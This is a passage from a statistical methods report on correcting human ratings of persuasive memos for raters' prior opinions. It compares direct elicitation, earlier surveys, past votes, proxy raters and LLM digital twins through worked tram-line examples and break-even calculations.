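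If all the instability is noise, one dimension of ideology explains a quarter of the variation in people's stable views. The corrected gap would then have a standard error of about 0.30 if the proxies matched the raters perfectly on that dimension, and probably a larger one if they matched only on party. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, a book that draws on British panel data, also finds that people often combine policy opinions in ways that don't follow an ideology. So for the tram, it is worth matching proxies on street and commute as well as party.

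The usual demographic questions seem to reveal little about how people judge texts. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) modelled the judgments of 5,002 people who had labelled online comments as toxic or not. Adding people's gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the model, and randomly shuffled groups did just as well. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that a group's average behaviour describes each member. However, the model had already learned from about 20 labels per person, whereas analysts need proxies mostly for raters without such a record.

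Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, ran a test closer to the proxy design. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on people's ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was, and used it to predict ratings by people who were not in the training data. Including the raters' age, gender, race and education made a negligible difference. These traits improved predictions for people in the training data, but mainly for those whose combination of traits was unique, so the model was using the traits to identify individuals.

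Neither experiment used party or profession, and judging whether an email is polite is different from having a view on public transport. Still, a developer that knows its raters' age, sex and education shouldn't assume these are enough to find good proxies.

### Judges and the politicians who appointed them

Political scientists have long used proxies for judges' views. Segal and Cover analysed newspaper editorials about Supreme Court nominees, but lower-court nominees attract much less coverage. The simplest substitute is the party of the president who appointed the judge. *The Judicial Common Space* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) offered a more detailed one. If only one senator from the judge's home state belongs to the president's party, the judge receives that senator's ideology score, based on votes in Congress. If both senators do, the judge receives their average, and if neither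 does, the judge receives the president's score.

*An Expert-Sourced Measure of Judicial Ideology* (Cope 2025) derives scores for federal appeals judges from lawyers' written evaluations and compares them with these proxies. The scores have a correlation of 0.68 with the appointing president's party and 0.64 with the Judicial Common Space. The president's party therefore accounts for nearly half of the variation in the lawyers' assessments. Ideology explains much less of the variation in the public's opinions. The result for judges may not carry over to other raters, because presidents choose judges partly for their views, while employers don't hire nurses for their views on trams.

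The Judicial Common Space still places some judges on the wrong side of the ideological center. Bill Clinton appointed Richard Tallman, a Republican lawyer, as part of a deal with a Republican senator. The Judicial Common Space scores Tallman as a moderate liberal because his state also had a Democratic senator, while the lawyers' evaluations place him as a moderate conservative. It scores John Minor Wisdom, an Eisenhower appointee who helped expand civil rights in the South, as a moderate conservative, but the evaluations place him among the most liberal 1 percent of judges.

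In 414 cases decided by full appeals courts, judges' votes correlated at 0.41 with the lawyers' scores, 0.35 with the appointing party and 0.32 with the Judicial Common Space, whose extra detail about senators didn't improve on party alone. The higher correlation for the lawyers' scores may be partly circular, since the lawyers had watched the judges at work, perhaps in some of the same cases. Scores based on who appointed the judge avoid that problem, as do proxies for raters.

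### Digital twins of individual raters

A language model can also replace the proxies. A *digital twin* is a model that predicts how one person would respond, based on that person's details or past answers. The personas that Rahman and colleagues gave their AI judges worked in much the same way. A developer could build a twin of each rater from sign-up data and ask the twins about the tram.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Park and colleagues built agents of 1,052 people. Agents with access to a person's interview and survey answers predicted other answers 86 percent as consistently as the person repeated them, compared with 74 percent for agents that had only demographics. But a twin can score well on this measure by giving the most common answer to each question. Such a twin can't help the analyst estimate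 b, which requires knowing how raters differ on the same question.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) measured those differences directly. The researchers invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and had GPT-4.1 answer as each of them. In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and GPT-4.1's, as a share of the scale. The correlation is between those two answers, across people on the same outcome.

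| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy figures capture almost nothing that matters for b. A model given no information about the person was nearly as accurate as one given 500 answers, but it was much worse at distinguishing people. The correlation for the model without personal information is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question. Correlations were lower on political outcomes, and the best of the other models and settings that Peng and colleagues tried reached only 0.232.

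A correlation of 0.2 means the twins capture about 4 percent of the variance. Even with perfect calibration, the corrected tram gap would have a standard error of about 0.67 with 400 raters, and reducing it to 0.20 would take about 4,800 raters.

Newer models give broadly similar results. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several, including DeepSeek V4-Flash, on the same kind of data. Most correlations for single questions were below 0.30, and results on about half of the tasks were within the range expected by chance. When the models predicted answers to personality questions, a selection of closely related information worked nearly as well as the full profile. A few of a rater's past answers about transport may therefore help predict their views on it more than hundreds of answers about other topics.

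Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.028 in 12 behavioural experiments, after removing the average difference between conditions. Many of those experiments, such as one on anchoring, had no obvious connection to the information in the profiles. They then turned to a topic where party clearly matters, asking what Democrats and Republicans think of each other and how they believe the other side sees them. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average correlation of 0.22 within each party, so it detected some differences between members of the same party. In all three model families they compared, the newer version matched average human results better, but in one family it was slightly worse at telling individuals apart.

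Past answers to similar questions can make a proxy more accurate. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that LLM twins of chief financial officers significantly predicted individual officers' survey answers, and did best when given the officers' answers to earlier surveys. But the twins lacked private information, such as pending orders. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites a model that Kim and Lee trained on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The model predicted missing answers well, but was less accurate on questions that nobody in the survey had answered. A question about a newly proposed tram line would be one of these.

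### Averages and variety in simulated panels

A developer might use twins only to estimate the panel's mean prior. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' mean answers differed from people's by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, which they say is about as accurate as averaging the answers of 10 people. In the tram panel, an error of that size would shift the mean prior by 0.21 and the corrected gap by 0.34. Surveying 100 real people instead would reduce the typical error in the gap to about 0.10.

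Digital twins may do worse on unfamiliar topics. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports errors of about 2 points on Donald Trump's approval rating and on congressional voting intention, and up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Its publisher, Verasight, is a survey firm with an interest in human samples, but the pattern is plausible because models are trained on many polls about Trump. An error of 12.8 points in the share of people who favour the tram would move the corrected gap by about 0.41.

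The errors also differ between groups. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Smith's companion piece, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, finds that twins are especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. When a twin's errors depend on party, a single adjustment to the panel's mean won't correct them.

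Exaggerated differences between groups make the estimate of b too small. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared three models' simulated answers with real answers to three American surveys. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. If simulated tram priors differed only by party and exaggerated the gap this much, the estimated b would be between 0.36 and 0.57 instead of 0.8. Simulated opinions within each party were also too uniform, most of all with GPT-6.1-Sol, which produced only 41 percent of the human spread.

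For estimating priors, however, predictions should vary less than the real priors do. If they are calibrated, their standard deviation equals that of the real priors multiplied by the correlation between predictions and priors. At a correlation of 0.2, the twins' answers should vary a fifth as much as people's. Peng and colleagues' twins varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, but they may still have varied too much for this purpose. If their spread were 60 percent of the human spread at that correlation, the estimated b would be a third of the true one.

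Making simulated people more diverse can make the correction worse. Bang and colleagues give each simulated person stable, randomly chosen departures from the party line, which makes the simulated public more lifelike. But these departures don't come from the real person's opinions, so they would only add noise to an estimate of a particular rater's prior.

A better remedy is to calibrate the twins on a validation sample. But the twins would add little to the sample's own answers when estimating the mean prior. Wang and colleagues explain that twins can reduce the variance of an estimated mean by a fraction no larger than the square of their correlation with people's answers. At a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of twins would make 200 human answers only as precise as 208.

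### Traits that affect the rating directly

The design assumes that the matching traits affect ratings only through the prior, whether the proxies are people or models. This assumption fails easily. Suppose half of the raters are engineers, who favour the tram by 0.54 more than the others on average, so g is 0.2. The engineers also score the memo supporting the line 0.2 points higher only because it looks like an engineering report. A regression on the group averages would estimate b as 0.99 instead of 0.8, while a regression on the raters' own priors would give 0.84.

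The extra error is five times as large with group averages because the analyst divides by the variance between groups, which is only a fifth of the total. In general, a direct effect of the matching trait adds 1/g times as much error as it would with exact priors. Poor proxies therefore magnify this kind of bias, as well as making the estimate of b less precise.

Adjusting for profession won't help if profession is the only matching trait. Everyone in a profession has the same borrowed prior, so once the analyst allows for each profession's own reaction to each memo, no variation in the priors is left for estimating b. With the raters' own priors, the analyst could compare engineers who disagree about the tram. Traits that make people equally generous to both memos do less harm, because they push the slope up for one memo and down for the other, and the two errors cancel if similar people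 rate each memo.

Using several topics can help separate a group's habits from its priors. Engineers may like technical memos about trams, housing and bus fares alike, but their average prior changes from topic to topic. If proxies answer a question on each topic, the analyst can treat engineers' preference for technical memos as constant and estimate b from how their ratings change with their priors. This doesn't work when the direct effect also depends on the topic. For example, people who live beside the proposed tram route may have unusually similar views of it, which makes them good proxies for one another, but they are also the most likely to notice wrong traffic figures in a memo.

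## Weighing measurement error against the distortion from asking

Direct elicitation usually measures raters' priors most accurately, but it can change the ratings, which the other designs leave alone. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the distortion depends first on how asking changes the scores, because correcting for priors also removes some kinds of distortion.

### Distortions that survive the correction

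The table uses the two tram memos and changes one thing at a time. The true gap is 1.0 in favour of the memo that opposes the line. The table assumes the analyst knows every prior exactly, so any remaining error comes from reactivity.

| Effect of asking | Raw gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| The agreement effect rises from 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| All scores rise by 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
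| Scores for the pro-tram memo fall by 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Quality differences shrink by 20% | 0.0 | 0.8 |

A stronger agreement effect does harm only if the developer uses it to correct the scores of people who weren't asked. When every rater answers the question, the correction removes nearly all of the increase, even if the priors are measured with some noise. With a reliability of 0.9, raising the agreement effect b from 0.8 to 1.0 lowers the corrected gap only from 0.92 to 0.90.

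A shift in the scores of only one memo does remain in the estimates. If the question mentions the tram's price, supporters and opponents alike may think about the cost and mark down the memo that recommends building the line. In the regression, this would look like lower quality. A weaker response to quality also remains. For example, raters who have just taken a side may read a memo mainly for its conclusion and pay less attention to its sources.

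In this example, a stronger agreement effect and a weaker response to quality each reduce the raw gap to zero, but only one of them is harmful. The raw scores therefore can't show whether asking did harm.

The 20 percent in the table is only an illustration, taken from the shrinkage that Jordan and colleagues found when survey respondents answered twice. The shrinkage was about the same among people who took many surveys as among people who took few, so their data give no reason to think that practised raters avoid it.

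### The break-even reliability

Suppose a developer can either ask for priors just before the rating or use a noisier measure that leaves the rating undisturbed. Noise leaves part of the agreement effect in the scores, so the undisturbed design gives a corrected gap of

true gap − 2·(1 − r)·b·(mean prior)

where r is the reliability of the noisier measure. If asking shrinks quality differences by a share d, and the directly asked prior has a reliability of r₀, direct elicitation gives

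(1 − d)·(true gap) − 2·(1 − r₀)·b·(mean prior)

The two designs are equally accurate when

r = r₀ − d·(true gap) / (2·b·(mean prior))

In the tram example, 2·b·(mean prior) is 0.8. If d is 0.2 and the directly asked prior has no measurement error, direct elicitation gives a gap of 0.8, and the break-even reliability is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Real answers also contain noise, and with r₀ = 0.9 the gap is 0.72 and the break-even reliability falls to 0.65.

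An earlier survey that shrinks the slope to 0.72 of its true value would pass this test. Fifty past votes on one-sided transport memos would also pass (0.84), but ten would not (0.51). For-or-against labels that are right 80 percent of the time clearly fail, because they also misstate the mean prior and give a gap of only 0.44.

The break-even point depends heavily on how much correction is needed. In the next table, the true gap stays at 1.0, the shrinkage at 20 percent and the reliability of the directly asked prior at 0.9.

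| Agreement effect (b) | Mean prior +0.25 | Mean prior +0.5 | Mean prior +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Below zero | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 1.2 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

A value below zero means that the developer would do better not to measure priors. With b at 0.4 and a mean prior of +0.25, the raw gap without asking about priors is 0.80, while asking and correcting gives 0.78. Direct elicitation is most useful for panels that lean heavily to one side and react strongly to agreement.

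Asking just before the rating is also more useful when the two memos are close in quality. Asking shrinks the gap in proportion to its size, so a small gap loses little, but the effect of agreement that remains after correcting with a noisy prior doesn't depend on the gap. If the memo against the tram is better by only 0.2, the break-even reliability rises to 0.85. A measure with a reliability of 0.5 would then give a corrected gap of −0.2 and rank the wrong memo first. Direct elicitation would give 0.08, which is too small but has the right sign. For a developer who only wants to know which of two similar answers is better, noise in the priors is therefore a bigger problem than a proportional loss of attention to quality.

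All of this assumes the raters lean towards the weaker memo. If their mean prior were −0.5, they would lean towards the better one, and noise in the priors would make the corrected gap too large. With direct elicitation, this upward error partly offsets the shrinkage and gives a gap of 0.88. The other measure would need a reliability of 0.85 to come as close to the true gap.

### Adding sampling error

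An analyst who knows a measure's reliability can correct the slope for measurement error, and no correction is needed if the measure is a calibrated prediction. In either case, a design that doesn't ask for priors just before the rating has no bias, but its estimate varies more from one sample to the next. The *root mean squared error*, the square root of (bias² + standard error²), combines bias and sampling error in a single number.

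The table assumes that each person rates one memo, that priors have a standard deviation of 0.6, and that everything else affecting a score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. It also assumes that the analyst has repaired or calibrated every measure correctly and knows the panel's mean prior. As before, asking just before the rating is assumed to shrink quality differences by 20 percent.

| Source of the priors | 100 raters | 400 raters | 1,600 raters |
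|---|---|---|---|
| Question just before the rating, reliability 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Question in an earlier session, reliability 0.8 and stability 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Prediction from records, a quarter of the variance | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Averages of large proxy groups, a fifth of the variance | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Digital twins, 4% of the variance | 1.35 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| No correction | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

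Larger panels favour the designs that don't disturb the rating, because more raters reduce sampling error but not the bias from asking. To do better than direct elicitation, asking in an earlier session needs about 80 raters, prediction from records about 510, proxy groups about 690 and digital twins about 4,100. With 100 raters, a correction based on digital twins is worse than no correction.

These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed distortion. If asking shrinks quality differences by 10 percent instead of 20, each threshold quadruples, so predictions from records would need about 2,050 raters.

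Some people who attend the earlier session also don't come back for the rating. If a developer can recruit only 400 people, at least 60 percent of them must return for the two-session design to do better than asking everyone just before the rating. The green card experiment kept about 70 percent of its participants, which would have been enough. Beck and colleagues kept 39 percent, which would leave 156 of the 400 raters and an error of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for asking just before the rating.

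*Balancing precision and retention in experimental design*, however, uses real data to show that measuring an outcome both before and after a treatment can improve precision even if a study loses a significant number of participants. But an earlier measurement of the same outcome predicts the later one well, whereas priors in this example account for only about 9 percent of the variation in scores for a memo. So the main reason to accept the dropout from an early question about the tram is that asking early avoids bias.

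### What can be known when the distortion is unknown

The break-even calculation requires a figure for the distortion, and usually nobody has one. In *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) work out what an experiment can establish without that figure. They study how the effect of a treatment depends on a moderator. In the tram example, the treatment is the side the memo takes, and the moderator is the rater's prior, reduced to for or against. The outcome must also be yes or no, such as whether the rater calls the memo good.

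Suppose raters state their priors first and then call the memos good in these proportions:

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Memo for the tram | 70% | 40% |
| Memo against the tram | 50% | 50% |

Supporters' approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for the memo favoring the line than for the memo opposing it, while opponents' is 10 points lower. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 0.30. The quality of the memos cancels out because both groups read the same ones. In the rating equation, with firm priors of +1 and −1, the interaction equals 4b, so a range for the interaction also gives a range for the agreement effect.

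The analyst needs an undisturbed rating and an undisturbed prior from the same person, and no rater can supply both in one session.

Blackwell and colleagues show that neither timing reveals even the sign of the interaction without further assumptions. If the question comes first, the interaction could be anywhere from −2 to 2, the widest range possible, because the question might have reversed every verdict. If the question comes afterwards, the range depends on the data but always includes everything from −1 to 1.

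Assuming that asking moves verdicts in only one direction helps only a little. If the question can only raise approval, the undisturbed share in each cell of the table could be anything from zero to the observed figure. The interaction then lies between −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9 and 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, and a range calculated this way always includes zero.

A bound on the share of raters whose verdicts the question changes is more useful. Let t be the largest such share in any cell. If the question changes all of these verdicts in the same direction, the true interaction is within 2t of the estimate. With an estimate of 0.30 and t = 0.10, the true interaction lies between 0.10 and 0.50, so raters do reward agreement.

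But for ratings of advice, it is a poor assumption that asking shifts every verdict in the same direction. The main worry is that asking makes raters more partisan, which would raise approval of memos they agree with and lower approval of the others. The shifts in all four cells would then inflate the interaction, and its true value could be as much as 4t below the estimate. In the example, it would lie between −0.10 and 0.30. If asking could shift verdicts either way in every cell, the range would be −0.10 to 0.70. Under either assumption, a 10 percent limit is no longer enough to establish the interaction's sign.

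The same arithmetic can test existing results. Stray and colleagues asked all participants for their position before the rating, and people who agreed with a one-sided response rated their approval about 0.27 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than people who disagreed. That corresponds to an interaction of about 0.54. If the question had produced this whole effect, it would have shifted average approval by 0.135 in each of the four cells, always in the partisan direction. One step on a five-point scale is 0.25, so more than half of the participants would have had to move a full step. The question may have enlarged the agreement effect, but it is very unlikely to have created it.

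### Randomised timing in Kenya

Blackwell and colleagues apply their method to a survey experiment in Kenya's Rift Valley, which has a long history of conflict over land. Participants heard a politician give either a generic speech or one that also raised the land issue, and then said how likely they were to support him. The researchers wanted to know whether the land appeal worked better on people who felt insecure about their own land.

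Asking about land security before the speech might bring the issue to everyone's mind and weaken the effect of the appeal, but if the question came afterwards, the appeal might change people's answers. The experiment therefore used *randomised timing*, randomly assigning each participant to answer before or after the speech.

In the reanalysis, 188 people answered before the speech and 187 afterwards. With either timing, the land appeal seemed to work better on insecure people, by roughly 25 to 50 percentage points, but the result was statistically significant only when the two groups were combined. The ranges based on random assignment alone included both large positive and large negative interactions, even when the groups were combined. This makes the agreement between two designs with different weaknesses less reassuring than it would otherwise be.

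The result was particularly fragile for people who answered after the speech. If the timing had changed the land answers of 2 percent of them, the interaction would lie between 0.38 and 0.64. At 7 percent the range reaches zero, and at 12 percent it runs from −1.02 to 1.14. Blackwell and colleagues consider 12 percent plausible, since that share of people felt only somewhat secure and had been personally affected by ethnic conflict. The speech hardly changed the average answer, but it could have made some people more worried and others less worried.

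For people who answered first, the range for the interaction reaches zero when the question changes about 20 percent of the answers about the candidate, assuming it changes them all in one direction. Without that assumption, the figure is about 10 percent. This group was small, so sampling error already made an interaction of zero possible.

Asking afterwards is probably even riskier with advice. Naveed and Fain's participants changed their opinion in about 37 percent of discussions, far above the 7 percent at which the Kenyan result became uncertain. Some of the assumptions that narrow the range are also less believable. One is that the control condition doesn't change people's answers. That is reasonable for a generic speech, but both tram memos try to persuade, so neither works as a control. A developer who has to ask afterwards could add a control by giving some of the raters a neutral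 text about the tram.

Blackwell and colleagues recommend indirect or earlier measurements where possible, such as voter files or a previous survey, and suggest randomised timing for pilot studies. The break-even calculation works out how much error in an indirect measure would cancel its advantage, which they don't do.

### A combined design

A developer with a large panel can combine several designs so that each supplies what the others lack. Suppose 2,000 regular raters will each score one of the tram memos.

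The developer first estimates every rater's prior from past votes, old posts or proxy groups, without asking about the tram. About two weeks before the rating, the developer sends a random 600 raters a survey about the city that includes four questions on the tram line, and 400 answer it. The developer can then use the inferred priors to check whether those 400 differ from the 200 who didn't answer.

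On the day of the rating, the developer randomly picks 400 of the 2,000 to answer the same four questions just before they see a memo. Their scores stay out of the main estimate, but their answers supply the panel's current mean prior, which corrects for any change in opinion since the survey. About 80 of the 400 will also have answered the survey, and the correlation between their two sets of answers estimates how much noise and drift have weakened the earlier ones. Comparing the 400's scores with everyone else's measures reactivity.

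That leaves 1,600 undisturbed ratings, about 320 of them from people who took the survey. Dividing the slope among these 320 by the correlation between the two sets of answers gives an estimate of b. With the spreads assumed above, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 0.2. Predict-then-debias can reduce the standard error by using the inferred priors of the other 1,280 raters. It adjusts the slope on the inferred priors by the error observed in the surveyed group.

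The inferred priors also help the analyst identify how asking changed the ratings. They exist for all the raters and predate the question, so the analyst can run the same regression on the 400 raters who were asked and the 1,600 who were not. A steeper slope among the 400 would suggest that asking strengthened the agreement effect. A different corrected gap would suggest a change in how raters responded to quality, or a shift in one memo's score.

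With a single pair of memos, however, the developer can detect only a large distortion. The difference in raw gaps between the 400 and the 1,600 has a standard error of about 0.18, so if asking removed 0.2 points from the gap, the developer would detect it only about one time in five. Repeating the experiment with the same raters on ten similar pairs of memos, across different topics, would reduce the standard error to roughly 0.06, provided that the chance errors in a person's scores are unrelated.

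Planted faults offer a more direct test. The developer writes two versions of one memo, identical except that one contains obviously wrong cost figures, and gives each rater one version. Both versions take the same side, so raters' agreement with that side affects both scores equally. The difference between the scores therefore measures how raters respond to quality, and the developer doesn't need to know their priors. If the fault normally lowers the score by 2 points, a 20 percent loss in that response would shrink the difference by 0.4 points, which a comparison of the same groups of 400 and 1,600 would detect about 60 percent of the time.

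Adding the 400 scores to the main estimate if this test finds no significant reactivity would be a mistake, as Liu and Zhang show. Using the experiment on "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", they simulated analysts who first tested for carryover and combined all the answers only if the test found none. The analysts' 95 percent intervals contained the true effect 92 percent of the time when there was no carryover, but only 43 percent of the time when carryover differed between the two question orders by 0.19 points on a three-point scale, partly because the test often missed the difference.

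The developer should therefore decide in advance to leave out the 400 scores, and report the whole interval for the measured reactivity. For later projects, the most useful figure is the smallest distortion in that interval. The less asking distorts the ratings, the more reliable an indirect measure has to be, so putting the smallest distortion into the break-even formula gives the highest reliability that such a measure might need. If the developer's existing records are already more reliable than that, a precise estimate of reactivity wouldn't change the decision.

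### The designs compared

The reliabilities below come mostly from the worked examples and will differ between panels. For proxies and digital twins, the figure is the share of the variance in priors that the estimate captures.

| Design | Main type of error | Reliability or share of variance | Reactivity left in the rating | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question just before the rating | Classical; differential if raters score to match their answer | About 0.5 for one question, 0.8 for four | All of it | A few questions per rater | Small panels, near-equal memos, or measuring reactivity |
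| Question in an earlier session | Classical, plus drift | About 0.7 after drift | Probably little | A second payment, and 30 to 60% may not return | Regular raters, with topics known in advance |
| Question after the rating | Post-treatment bias in either direction | Not meaningful if the advice changed the answer | None | A few questions per rater | Traits that advice can't change |
| Past votes | Classical, or Berkson after calibration; no natural zero point | 0.51 after 10 votes on the topic, 0.84 after 50 | None from a question | Low if records exist | Platforms with long voting records |
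| Past writing | Wrong labels; differential if accuracy depends on the writer | 0.49 for labels that are 80% accurate in the tram city | None, unless a consent request reveals the topic | Cheap labelling, but consent is needed and many raters are silent | Raters who have written about the question itself |
| Matched proxy raters | Berkson if the groups are large | 0.05 to 0.25 | None | A survey of other people | Estimating the mean prior, or large panels without records |
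| Digital twins | Berkson, but only after calibration | About 0.04 | None | Low, plus a validation sample | Very large panels with no better source |
| Combined design | A mixture that the validation sample helps to estimate | Depends on the records and the survey | None in the main sample; measured in a separate group | Highest | Large rating programmes that cover many topics |
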